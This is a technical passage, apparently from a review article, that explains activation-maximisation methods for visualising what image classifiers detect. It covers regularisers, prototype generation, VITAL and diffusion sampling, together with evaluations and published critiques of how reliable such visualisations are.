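where $S_c(I)$ is the class score. $R(I)$ is the regulariser, here a penalty that is large for unwanted kinds of image, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) gives the same formula with any criterion in place of the class score, so it also works for a single channel or a group of neurons.

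The network's weights stay fixed, and an algorithm changes the pixels:

1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Run the network forward and read the class score.
3. Backpropagate to the pixels to get the gradient of the objective.
4. Move each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the objective.
5. Shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random.
6. Return to step 2, usually several hundred times.

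Steps 2 to 4 amount to the update

$$I_{t+1} = I_t + \eta\, \nabla_I\left[S_c(I_t) - \lambda R(I_t)\right]$$

where $\eta$ is the step size.

The linear classifier $S_c(I) = w_c^{T}I + b_c$ shows what the penalty does. Its gradient is $w_c$ everywhere, so without a penalty the pixel values would grow forever. If the penalty is the sum of the squared pixel values, the objective peaks where $w_c - 2\lambda I = 0$, which gives

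$$I^{*} = \frac{w_c}{2\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, a pixel with a weight of 0.6 ends at a value of 3, and one with a weight of −0.2 ends at −1. The synthesised image therefore shows the weights and describes the class completely. A convolutional network has no single set of pixel weights, so the result depends on where the ascent starts and which path it takes.

### Why the bare objective produces noise

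Without a regulariser, the score rises but the image usually looks like static. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports high-frequency artefacts, which are patterns that change sharply from one pixel to the next, and compares them to those in adversarial examples. Tagade and Rumbelow warn that unconstrained images lack features representative of the class.

One reason is the number of pixels. A colour image 224 pixels wide and high contains 150,528 values, and the gradient shows which way to change each one to raise the class score. Suppose the gradient entries have an average size of 0.002 and pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changing every value by 0.01 in that direction, which a person could hardly see, would then raise the score by about 3, as long as the gradient stayed roughly constant. If the other scores did not change, the odds of the class would rise twentyfold.

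The optimisation can raise a class score without changing neighbouring pixels in the same direction. Stripes might also raise the zebra score, but the objective alone does not favour them over thousands of unrelated adjustments. *The Mind's Eye* (Stergiou, 2021) attributes the unrealistic results to the vast number of possible images and patterns the optimisation can reach.

### Smoothness penalties and random transformations

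A common regulariser is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Addepalli, Tamboli and colleagues (2020), in *Saliency-Driven Class Impressions for Feature Visualization of Deep Neural Networks*, subtracted it from the class score:

$$S_c(I) - \lambda \sum_{i,j}\left(|I_{i+1,j}-I_{i,j}| + |I_{i,j+1}-I_{i,j}|\right)$$

In a single row of pixels, the values 0, 1, 0, 1 have a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 have a total variation of 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalties are 1.5 and 0.5, so the alternating row is worth choosing only if its class score is at least 1 higher.

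Addepalli and colleagues synthesised an image of a tench, a freshwater fish, starting from an average image with noise added. With the penalty, the texture looked more like that of a real fish and the eye stood out more. They point out that blurring the finished image would not have the same effect. A blur weakens every edge, but an edge can remain despite the penalty if it raises the class score enough.

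Random transformations also remove fine noise. Shrinking an image to half its width averages neighbouring pixels, so the row 0, 1, 0, 1 becomes 0.5, 0.5 and the pattern disappears. The row 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, which still has its edge. If the algorithm keeps shifting, rotating and rescaling the image, only patterns that raise the score under most of these changes keep getting stronger. In effect, it maximises the average score over many versions of the image.

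Many methods combine these remedies. *SALVE* (2025) starts from random noise, penalises large pixel values and total variation, and applies random transformations at every step.

A smooth image can still have an unnatural composition. When Addepalli and colleagues synthesised a "Madagascar cat", the image contained two cats after 100 iterations, three after 200 and four after 500. Optimisation can raise the class score by improving the existing features or by making them cover more pixels, and here it did both.

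To get a single object, Addepalli and colleagues gave each pixel its own step size, based on the gradients accumulated so far, so that influential regions developed faster. After 500 iterations, their algorithm regrew the image from the most active region, inside a circle whose radius increased from 1 to 150 pixels. The published examples look tidier than those of the earlier method, but the comparison is only visual. Limiting the image to one cat also hides that this network gives higher scores to images with more cats.

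### Optimising waves instead of pixels

Any image can be written as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves form broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves form fine detail. *Feature Visualization*, the Distill article by Olah and colleagues, recommends optimising the strengths of these waves instead of the pixel values. Görgün and colleagues call this one of the most widely used approaches.

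The change matters because the algorithm can scale each wave before adding it to the image. Suppose that it optimises a number $z_f$ for each frequency $f$ and gives the wave a strength of $z_f/f$. If $g_f$ is the rate at which the score changes with the wave's strength, then one step of plain gradient ascent changes that strength by

$$\Delta\left(\frac{z_f}{f}\right) = \frac{\eta\, g_f}{f^{2}}$$

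One factor of $1/f$ comes from the gradient with respect to $z_f$, and the other from converting $z_f$ back into a strength. For the same $g_f$, a wave that repeats 50 times across the image changes 100 times more slowly than one that repeats 5 times, so broad shapes form first and noise builds up slowly.

This technique, called preconditioning, changes the path of the ascent, so that after a limited number of steps it ends at a different image. The objective stays the same. Every image can still be reached, including the noisy ones, and the same images have the highest scores.

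MACO, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2023, imposes a stricter limit. It fixes the strength of every wave at the value found in typical photographs and optimises only the phases, which determine where the peaks of each wave fall. Natural strengths alone do not make an image natural, because waves with natural strengths and random phases look like clouds. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* therefore overstates the effect of MACO when it says that the method ensures that the image stays within the distribution of natural images.

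*Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) still uses preconditioning, combined with a penalty on bright pixels that promotes dark backgrounds. The penalty may suit pictures of nerve cells, but it means that a dark background in the synthesised image is not evidence about the network.

### What regularisers and generators bring with them

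Every regulariser influences the final image. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, make this precise by showing that the optimised image is the most probable one under the distribution

$$\pi(I) \propto \exp\left(S_c(I) - \lambda R(I)\right)$$

Zhou and colleagues write this for any score, including the class score. The factor $\exp(-\lambda R(I))$ acts as an assumption, independent of the network, about which images are likely. When the penalty $R$ is total variation, the assumption is that smooth images are more likely. If a synthesised zebra has soft, broad stripes, they might therefore come from the network, the penalty or both.

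They also object to looking only at the most probable image, because it can be very different from a typical one. Suppose each of the 150,528 values in an image is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The most probable image has every value at zero, yet almost every sample is full of noise and lies at a distance of about 388 from it. Similarly, an image with an extreme class score may have little in common with the images that usually receive a high score.

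Generator networks add a much stronger assumption. A generator $G$ is a separate network that has learned to turn a list of numbers $z$ into a realistic picture. Researchers keep the generator and the classifier fixed and optimise only the list:

$$z^{*} = \arg\max_{z}\ S_c(G(z))$$

The algorithm can now produce only images that the generator can make, so the results look far more natural. But some of that appearance comes from the generator. If a classifier responded only to stripes, a generator trained on animal photographs might still add four legs and a head, because stripes usually appear with them in those photographs. Görgün and colleagues call this the main drawback of generators, since it is unclear which parts of the image reflect the classifier.

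*DEXTER* (2025) generates images with Stable Diffusion and optimises the words of the text prompt. For classes, it maximises the logarithm of the probability instead of the raw score, so it can also increase this value by lowering the scores of other classes. The prompt makes the result easier to describe, but Zhou and colleagues argue that it also excludes visual properties that are hard to put into words.

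### Prototype Generation, step by step

Tagade and Rumbelow's *Prototype Generation* uses no generator and optimises the pixels directly. For the class "zebra", their algorithm works as follows:

1. Fill an image of 224 by 224 pixels with random colour values between 0 and 1.
2. Adjust it until the network gives every class roughly the same probability. With 1,000 classes, this is about 0.1% each.
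3. Normalise the pixel values in the way the network expects, and apply a random affine transformation, which rescales, rotates and shifts the image.
4. Run the network forward and compute the loss.
5. Backpropagate to the pixels and update them with Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm, at a learning rate of 0.05.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 512 steps.

Step 2 is needed because a network may already assign a higher probability to some class when given random noise, and the ascent would then start from an image with traces of that class. Tagade and Rumbelow call the quantity minimised in this step the probability variance loss.

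The loss in step 4 has two parts:

$$L = L_c + L_{hf}$$

$L_c$ is the negative of the class score, so lowering it raises the score. $L_{hf}$ is the high-frequency loss, which penalises large differences between adjacent pixels, as total variation does.

Adam adapts the step for each pixel. It keeps a running average $\hat{m}$ of the gradient and another, $\hat{v}$, of the squared gradient, then makes the update

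$$I \leftarrow I - 0.05\,\frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a pixel's gradient is always 0.002, then $\hat{m}$ and $\sqrt{\hat{v}}$ are both 0.002 and the pixel moves by 0.05, enough to cross the whole range from 0 to 1 in 20 steps. If the gradient alternates between 0.002 and −0.002, $\hat{m}$ is close to zero and the pixel hardly moves. This probably strengthens the effect of the random transformations. A change that helps in one position and hurts in another receives gradients of both signs, which largely cancel out.

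By definition, a prototype must produce activations close to those of natural images, but neither part of the loss compares the two. The comparison affects the synthesis only through the choice of transformations. Tagade and Rumbelow tried five ranges each for scale, rotation and translation, including no transformation as one of the five, which gave 125 combinations. For each combination, they synthesised a goldfish image with ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. They then compared its activations with the average activations of 100 goldfish photographs from the training set, calculating path similarity as the rank correlation at each layer, averaged over all layers.

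| Scale | Rotation (up to) | Translation (share of the image) | Path similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 1.3 | 180° | 0.5 | 0.564 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 30° | 0.5 | 0.563 |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 30° | 0.5 | 0.562 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 60° | 0.1 | 0.561 |
| 0.7 to 1.3 | 30° | 0.5 | 0.560 |

Tagade and Rumbelow chose the settings in the top row for their prototypes. The differences among the top five are so small that a new random starting image might change their order, but the choice could still affect what the prototypes look like. Rotations of up to 180° can turn the image upside down, so the optimisation may favour textures and colours over shapes that the network recognises only when upright. This might matter little for a goldfish, but it could matter more for an ambulance or a person in an academic gown. The settings were chosen using only one class, which is a narrow basis for applying them to all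 1,000.

The search also used photographs before the method produced any of its "data-independent" prototypes, and Tagade and Rumbelow tuned the method on the measure they later used to evaluate it.

*Prototype Generation* compares its prototypes with images from Lucent, a public implementation of the approach in *Feature Visualization*, and attributes Lucent's less representative images to optimisation over waves. The comparison cannot isolate that cause, because Lucent also lacks the high-frequency loss and nobody had tuned its transformations for path similarity. Running Prototype Generation with waves as the only change would have been a better test.

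### Synthesising several facets of a class

Each run produces one image, but a class often has several facets. For example, photographs of zebras include close-ups of heads, whole animals from the side and distant herds. Starting again from different noise might produce another facet or much the same image.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune addressed this in 2016 with multifaceted feature visualisation. They used clusters of real images to start separate optimisations, so that each run began near a different facet. Stergiou adapted the idea in *The Mind's Eye*. The algorithm records the activations of real images at a chosen layer, compresses them to points on a plane and groups the points into clusters. For each cluster, it takes the ten images nearest the centre and weights them by their distance $d_n$ from it. Apart from a small constant, the weights are

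$$w_n = \frac{e^{1/d_n}}{\sum_m e^{1/d_m}}$$

With only two photographs, at distances of 1 and 2, their weights would be 0.62 and 0.38. The starting image is the weighted average of the photographs, and the target $t$ is the weighted average of their activations.

The weights can be very uneven. If one image is at a distance of 0.1 and the other nine are at a distance of 1, the nearest image gets 99.9% of the weight, so the "facet" is practically one photograph.

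The loss combines three terms:

$$L = AD - DM + \lambda \sum_j \lVert a_{i-1,j} \rVert$$

$DM$ multiplies the synthesised image's activations by the target activations and sums the products for the strongest channels. $AD$ measures the distance between the two sets of activations, and the last term discourages unnecessary activity in the previous layer. For a target of (3, 1), activations that match it exactly give a $DM$ of 10, while activations of (30, 0) give 90. The $AD$ term keeps the optimisation from exaggerating one channel in this way.

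The loss does not include the class score. Stergiou calls the method class-agnostic because it shows which features a layer extracts from a set of images, whatever their class. It describes a facet of "zebra" only if the images are of zebras, and even then it may show features that have little effect on the zebra score. Since each run starts from an average of real photographs, some shapes in the result may come directly from those photographs. Stergiou's examples include bananas, padlocks and screws, and show variations in number and orientation, but the evaluation is entirely visual.

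Video raises the same problem in a larger space. *Leaping Into Memories* (Stergiou and Deligiannis, 2023) introduces LEAPS, a method for action-recognition networks that starts from eight frames of noise and a real "stimulus" clip of the chosen action. Minimising its loss raises the probability of the action and brings the average activations at each layer closer to those for the clip. A coherence term keeps consecutive frames similar and pushes other pairs apart. Applying this term to every layer made the videos almost static, so LEAPS uses it only at the last layer.

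One clip shows only one version of an action. To add features that the clip lacks, LEAPS uses a second network, the verifier, and matches the mean and variance of the verifier's activations to values stored during its training. These values describe the training videos in general, not the particular action.

Stergiou and Deligiannis tested how often the networks assigned the synthesised videos to the intended action. For a 3D version of ResNet-50, the results were:

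| Method | Recognised by the explained network | Recognised by the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Activation maximisation | 41.4% | 5.8% |
| Matching the clip | 67.9% | 53.1% |
| Matching the clip and the verifier's statistics | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Full method, with the coherence term | 86.7% | 68.5% |

The second row is the fairest test by the verifier, because those videos were synthesised without it. The increase from 5.8% to 53.1% shows that the clip makes the results much more recognisable to another network. However, the clip is a real example of the action, so some of the improvement may come from copying it. Using the verifier during synthesis creates the same problem as using a generator, because the features it adds may come from its own training and not from the network under study.

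### VITAL: matching the activations of real images

VITAL, which Görgün and colleagues presented at the ICCV conference in 2025, removes the class score from the objective. It instead optimises an image so that its activations have the same distribution as those of real images of the class. Prototype Generation uses closeness to natural activations only to guide the choice of transformations, whereas VITAL optimises this closeness at every step.

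For a class, VITAL uses 50 random training photographs as reference images. At several layers, it compares each channel of the synthesised image with the same channel of the references. Suppose that a channel has four positions, with activations of (2, 9, 4, 7) for the synthesised image and (1, 0, 6, 3) for a reference. The algorithm sorts the reference values and assigns them by rank. The largest activation, 9, gets a target of 6, the next largest gets 3, and so on, which gives a target of (0, 6, 1, 3). The loss for the channel is the average squared difference:

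$$\frac{(2-0)^2 + (9-6)^2 + (4-1)^2 + (7-3)^2}{4} = 9.5$$

With 50 references, the algorithm sorts the values in each one and averages them at each rank. It sums the losses over the chosen layers, adds small penalties for total variation and large pixel values, and updates the pixels by gradient descent.

Sorting removes the position of each activation but keeps the number of strong ones. If real photographs of a cat produce a few strong activations in an eye-detecting channel, an image covered in eyes produces too many and the loss rises. This discourages the repetition that Addepalli and colleagues observed, but doesn't limit the image to one object. Early layers mostly contribute colour and texture, and later layers contribute shape.

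Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with optimisation over waves, MACO and DeepInversion. DeepInversion, from 2020, raises the class score while matching the mean and variance of the activations to stored values, much as LEAPS does with its verifier. The researchers synthesised images for every ImageNet class with three random starts. The results for ResNet-50 were:

| Images | Classified correctly by ResNet-50 | FID (lower is closer to real images) | Classified correctly by CLIP |
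|---|---|---|---|
| Waves | 21.3% | 422.4 | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 360.7 | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100.0% | 35.8 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 58.8 | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | – | 69.1% |

FID compares the statistics of a network's features for two sets of images. CLIP is a separate network that matches images with text, and it chose among the names of the 1,000 classes.

ResNet-50 misclassified most of the images from the first two methods, even though both explicitly raise its class score. Görgün and colleagues blame irrelevant features that mislead the network. For example, it labelled MACO's picture of a Maltese dog "silky terrier", with "coral reef" second. The settings may also have contributed. Both methods optimised small random crops of the image, with an average size of 0.25, but the test used the whole image, which may not score highly for the class even if its crops do.

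The FID results favour VITAL less than Görgün and colleagues claim. They report a gap of over an order of magnitude, but MACO's FID for ResNet-50 is only about six times VITAL's, and DeepInversion scores better than both. They also say they calculated every FID from ResNet-50's features, but their supplement shows that the main table uses each network's own features. With ResNet-50's features for all five networks, MACO's FID is between 1.6 and 6.1 times VITAL's. FID is also close to what VITAL optimises, so a good score is partly expected.

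CLIP provides a better comparison because VITAL does not use it. The lead over DeepInversion is large, and VITAL's images are almost as recognisable as real photographs. VITAL also leads on two other convolutional networks, scoring 63.5% on ConvNeXt and 58.7% on DenseNet-121, while no other method exceeded 11% on either.

People also found VITAL's images easier to recognise. In one study, 58 participants rated how well images matched a class name or a set of reference images, and wrote descriptions of other images. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The written descriptions' median similarity to the correct class name was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods. A second study gave 42 participants an existing multiple-choice test with only four classes. They were right every time with both VITAL and DeepInversion, but were slightly more confident with VITAL (2.81 out of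 3, compared with 2.62).

Images score higher in these tests when they look more like their class. If a network recognised zebras only by their fur, a faithful image of what it detects might be a patch of stripes, and participants might rate that below a complete zebra. VITAL's reference photographs supply the rest of the animal whether or not the network uses it to recognise the class.

Görgün and colleagues found this problem with the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom. By default, VITAL shows the whole mushroom. When they weighted the activations by their relevance to the class score, using layer-wise relevance propagation, only the cap and the colour of its spore print remained. They acknowledge a trade-off between images that people understand easily and images that are faithful to the network's reasoning, but they leave relevance out of their standard class images and use it mainly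 for neurons inside the network.

The reference images also affect the result in ways the network's own classification does not show. When Görgün and colleagues mixed 20 images from outside the class into the reference set, ResNet-50 still classified 99.9% of the synthesised images correctly, but CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 47.3%.

A high class score is weak evidence that the image represents the class well. Five clean reference photographs gave a CLIP accuracy of 57.6%, and increasing the number from 50 to 100 did not improve it further.

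The same dependence on references can help find facets. Görgün and colleagues divided the training photographs of three classes into ten clusters each and synthesised an image from the 50 photographs nearest each cluster's centre. The images covered different parts of each class instead of converging on one appearance.

VITAL takes about 40 seconds per class image, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO and one to three minutes for DeepInversion. It has trouble with complicated layouts, such as an ambulance or a vacuum cleaner, and its image of a Persian cat has an unrealistic structure. Görgün and colleagues attribute the missing local detail to distribution matching. Sorting the activations discards their positions, so the loss function does little to keep the eyes in the right place relative to the nose.

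### Sampling images instead of finding a maximum

A 2026 method, EnergyDPS, produces a range of images instead of searching for the best one. Zhou and colleagues start with a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into a realistic picture by removing the noise in many small steps. They then sample from the distribution

$$q_{\beta}(I) \propto p(I)\, e^{\beta s(I)}$$

where $p(I)$ is the probability of the image under the diffusion model, $s(I)$ is the activation to be explained and $\beta$ sets its influence. At $\beta = 0$, the samples are ordinary generated pictures. At $\beta = 1$, an image whose activation is higher by 2 becomes about 7.4 times more likely relative to the others. To draw a sample, the algorithm predicts the finished picture at each denoising step, computes the gradient of the activation and nudges the image in that direction.

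Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from DINOv3, a large vision network trained without class labels. The autoencoder is an additional network that separates activations into simpler components. They tuned the methods to reach similar activations, then had four people rate sets of four images without knowing which method had produced them. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, which optimises prompts for a diffusion model.

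The comparison is fairer because the activations were matched, rather than each method reaching a different level. But the study did not include VITAL or explain any class scores, so it does not show that EnergyDPS would produce better pictures of a class such as "zebra". EnergyDPS is also slower than direct optimisation and needs more memory. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the diffusion model may bias the results towards natural-looking pictures and miss unnatural patterns that the network responds to.

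## Whether the network treats synthesised images like real ones

A synthesised image of a zebra can get a high zebra score through internal activations that no photograph of a zebra would produce. Such an image shows something that raises the score, but it is a poor guide to how the network classifies photographs. A viewer can't tell from the image alone whether it has this problem, because even a natural-looking image may activate the network in unusual ways.

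### Altered networks

Geirhos and colleagues call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's synthesised image without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data. They altered trained networks to show that activation maximisation is unreliable in this sense.

Researchers altered Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet) so that the image synthesised for each class in the last layer was that of a different class. Accuracy fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. They could also make a unit's synthesised image show an arbitrary picture, such as the *Mona Lisa*. In ResNet-50, they made all 512 units of one layer produce almost the same image without changing the network's accuracy.

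Two networks can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes, so Geirhos and colleagues also compared individual predictions. On 10,000 newer photographs of ImageNet's classes, the altered Inception-V1 agreed with the original 99.52% of the time. On 5,878 photographs of objects outside those classes, it agreed 98.62% of the time. The altered ResNet-50 always agreed with the original on both sets.

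These results show that a unit's synthesised image can be unrelated to its behaviour on photographs. The images produced during activation maximisation look unlike photographs at every step, so the network's response to them need not match its response to photographs. An auditor who did not train the network therefore cannot rely on synthesised images to learn how it behaves. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a company that hides a model's behaviour from a regulator.

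However, the altered networks do not show that ordinary training has the same effect. Geirhos and colleagues also concede that a particular alteration is easy to detect once people know about it, although someone could then devise another. Real images are not a complete safeguard either, since Nanfack and colleagues changed which photographs most strongly activated a network's units without changing the synthesised images.

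### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues then tested an unaltered network. Photographs of cats share features such as paws, so they should activate some of the same units. If a synthesised image of a cat shows what the network detects in those photographs, it should activate many of these units too. The researchers call this a sanity check and use path similarity as the measure.

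At each layer, they compared the activations for two images by Spearman's rank correlation. This ranks the $n$ activations in each image from largest to smallest and uses the differences $d_i$ between the two ranks of each activation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose that four units have activations of (8, 5, 2, 1) for one photograph and (6, 7, 3, 0) for another. Only the first two units swap ranks, so the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and the rank correlation is 0.8. Multiplying all the activations for one image by ten would not change the correlation. This favours synthesised images, which often produce much larger activations than photographs do.

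A raw correlation is hard to interpret because even unrelated photographs have some similarity. Geirhos and colleagues therefore put the results on a scale with two reference points:

$$\text{normalised similarity} = \frac{\rho_{\text{synthesised}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{same}}$ is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, $\rho_{\text{different}}$ is the average between photographs of different classes, and $\rho_{\text{synthesised}}$ is the average between photographs and synthesised images of the same class. If these are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.42, the normalised similarity is 0.2. A score of 1 means the synthesised image is as similar to photographs of its class as they are to one another, and 0 means it is no more similar to them than photographs of other classes are.

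The researchers calculated only a sample of the correlations, because comparing every possible pair of photographs would have taken about 1,800 years. Inception-V1 has 138 layers and sub-layers, the largest with 802,816 activations, and the computer calculated only about three correlations a second. The researchers chose ten classes at random and synthesised ten images for each class with the method from *Feature Visualization*. They excluded photographs that the network had misclassified.

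Normalised similarity was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network, meaning that synthesised images of cats were about as unlike photographs of cats as photographs of flowers or pizzas were. Similarity rose in the last third. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation also showed this pattern.

The rise in similarity near the end of the network is weak evidence that it processes synthesised and real images alike. The synthesis maximises a score computed from the last layers, so some similarity there is almost inevitable. The middle layers are more informative. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a synthesised image may differ from a photograph in colour and texture, which would affect the early layers, but they expect it to resemble photographs in the layers that respond to parts of objects. They found that synthesised images did not resemble photographs for much of the network.

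They conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". This conclusion is broader than a test of ten classes, one network and one synthesis method can support.

The measure may also give synthesised images low scores because of their layout. It compares activations position by position. Synthesised images often repeat a pattern across the whole frame, while photographs of any class usually have one main subject near the centre. The layout that photographs share adds to the similarity between photographs of different classes, which defines the zero point. A synthesised image of a cat could therefore activate the right channels in the wrong places and still score 0. Averaging each channel over its positions before calculating the correlation would have tested this explanation.

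A reviewer suggested that synthesised images might score badly only because they differ from the training photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the two reference points with the newer ImageNet photographs and again with the photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes. In both sets, photographs of the same class were much more similar to one another than synthesised images were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. The researchers concluded that an ordinary change of dataset could not explain the result.

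This control is weaker than it appears, because it compares each new dataset only with itself. Two photographs of the same unfamiliar object can produce similar activations even if the network processes both unusually. Comparing drawings of cats with photographs of cats would have matched the original test more closely.

An image could also pass the check and still be a poor explanation. Geirhos and colleagues imagine training photographs in which every cow stands on grass, and a unit that responds only to the grass. A realistic synthesised picture of a cow on grass would pass because it would activate the network much as the photographs do, but a person would wrongly conclude that the unit responds to cows.

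### The reply from Prototype Generation

Tagade and Rumbelow accepted path similarity as a measure and tried to show that better synthesis could pass the check. Their prototypes maximise a class score under random transformations and a smoothness penalty. They proposed that a prototype should be closer to the average activations of its class than any single photograph is:

$$\rho(\bar{A}_\ell, A_\ell^{P}) \geq \rho(\bar{A}_\ell, A_\ell^{I}) \quad \text{for every layer } \ell \text{ and photograph } I$$

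Here $\bar{A}_\ell$ is the average of the activations at layer $\ell$ over photographs of the class, and $A_\ell^{P}$ and $A_\ell^{I}$ are the activations at that layer for the prototype and for one photograph, respectively.

The experiment used 11 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with 100 photographs from each to estimate the average. It then measured how closely the prototype, photographs of the same class and photographs of other classes matched that average.

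| Compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Layers in which the condition held | 38 of 67 | 147 of 224 |

The first three rows are mean rank correlations over all layers. Putting them into the normalisation formula gives about 1.4 for ResNet-18 and 1.6 for InceptionV1, compared with 1 for photographs of the same class. Tagade and Rumbelow also compared their prototypes with images from the older Lucent implementation for three classes on ResNet-18. The prototypes scored 0.61 for a mosquito net, 0.53 for an Alaskan malamute and 0.54 for a flute, compared with Lucent's 0.33 for the mosquito net, 0.22 for the malamute and 0.31 for the flute.

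These results are good evidence that synthesised images need not have the low similarity Geirhos and colleagues found. But they do not fully meet Tagade and Rumbelow's own condition, which applies to every layer and every photograph. The experiment compared the prototype's correlation with the photographs' average, which is easier to beat than the best photograph's, and the prototype still fell short in 29 of ResNet-18's 67 layers. The prototypes did better on a second measure, the total absolute difference from the average activations. They were closer to the average than photographs were in 55 of 67 layers in ResNet-18 and 150 of 223 in InceptionV1.

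The more serious difficulty is that the average may not resemble any real image. Suppose a class contains equal numbers of close-ups, which produce activations of (10, 0, 3) in three units, and distant views, which produce (0, 8, 3). The average is then (5, 4, 3). The close-ups have a rank correlation of 0.5 with this average, and the distant views −0.5. A synthesised image with activations of (5, 4, 3) would have a correlation of 1, although no photograph produces that combination.

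An individual photograph also contains details atypical of its class, such as an unusual background, which push its activations away from the average. A prototype can score higher than the photographs by omitting such details. Geirhos and colleagues avoided this advantage by comparing synthesised images with individual photographs, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Tagade and Rumbelow could have answered the criticism more directly by repeating the original comparison with their prototypes.

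The network could compute the class score differently for a synthesised image and an individual photograph even if their activations matched closely. A correlation measures how similar the two patterns of activation are, not which activations affected the score. In the example of the cow on grass, most of the matching activations could come from the cow even though only the grass affects the score. To test whether the computation is the same, researchers would have to suppress the same units for both kinds of image and compare the effect on the score.

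The scale is also narrow. Photographs of other classes reach 0.41 on ResNet-18, compared with 0.50 for photographs of the same class, so most of the correlation reflects what photographs have in common whatever they show. The raw results for same-class and different-class photographs stay close for most of the network and separate only near the end. When the two reference points are very close, normalisation turns a tiny difference into a large one. If they are 0.50 and 0.48, for example, a synthesised image at 0.52 gets a normalised score of 2.

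Tagade and Rumbelow tuned their transformations for path similarity, which partly explains a high score on that measure. They tuned on the goldfish class, which was not among the 11 test classes, and the settings also worked on InceptionV1, so the method does not work only on the class and network used for tuning. But the experiment does not show whether the prototypes would do equally well on a measure that was not used to design them.

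The problem is greater for methods that optimise internal similarity directly, as VITAL does. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses a related "plausibility" score, the distance between a synthesised image and real images of its class in the network's intermediate layers. It acknowledges that methods that use a learned model of natural images inevitably do better on this score, and that no single score is enough to evaluate a method.

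Tagade and Rumbelow tested ordinary trained networks, and they say that they do not address the network alterations that Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated. Someone who has reason to distrust a network's developer therefore cannot rely on prototypes any more than on the older images.

### What a maximum reveals about a function

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when a maximising image could be guaranteed to reveal how a unit behaves. They treat the unit as a function $f$ that takes an image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and gives an output between 0 and 1. They assume that visualisation works perfectly, finding both the lowest and the highest output and an input that produces each:

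$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\ x_{\max},\ f_{\min},\ f_{\max})$$

A person then uses this information to predict $f(x)$ for other images. The theorems cover any prediction rule, including a person's judgement.

One rule always works to some extent. Guessing halfway between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ can never be wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem states that, without further knowledge, no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any function $f$ and any prediction rule $D$, there is a function $f'$ with the same visualisation for which

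$$\max_x \left|f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x)\right| \geq \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

The proof needs only two simple functions. With a single pixel $x$, they can be

$$f_1(x) = \max(0,\ 2x - 1), \qquad f_2(x) = \min(1,\ 2x)$$

Both $f_1$ and $f_2$ have a minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, so they can have the same visualisation. But at $x = 0.5$, $f_1$ is 0 and $f_2$ is 1, so any prediction made from the visualisation must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A second theorem shows that a person cannot even tell whether the output is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

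The zebra classifiers $a(b+c)$ and $ab(1+c)$ illustrate the same problem with named features. Both give their highest score, 2, when stripes ($a$), mane ($b$) and grass ($c$) are all present, and 0 when all are absent. Activation maximisation would therefore produce the same image for both. However, an image with stripes and grass but no mane scores 1 on the first classifier and 0 on the second, because only the second requires a mane.

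Knowing more about the function helps less than one might expect:

| Knowledge about the function | Can its maximum and minimum guarantee good predictions elsewhere? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| It is a neural network, even one trained to the lowest possible expected loss | No |
| It consists of linear pieces | No |
| Its output never falls as the inputs rise, or never rises | No |
| It is convex (it never bends downwards) | No, though the proven minimum error is a quarter of the range instead of half |
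| Its output cannot change faster than a known limit | Only a prediction of whether the output is nearer the maximum or the minimum, and only if the limit is low |
| It is linear in several inputs | Not in general |
| It is linear in one input, or constant | Yes, exactly |

The result for linear functions is compatible with the earlier example, in which a synthesised image described a linear classifier completely, because that example used a penalty. Without a penalty, the functions $x_1$ and $1 - x_2$, with both pixels between 0 and 1, each have a minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. Subtracting the sum of the squared pixel values moves the first function's peak to (0.5, 0) and the second's to (0, 0), so the two functions have different synthesised images. Geirhos and colleagues mention that regularisation could help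 in this way for linear functions, but a deep network is far from linear.

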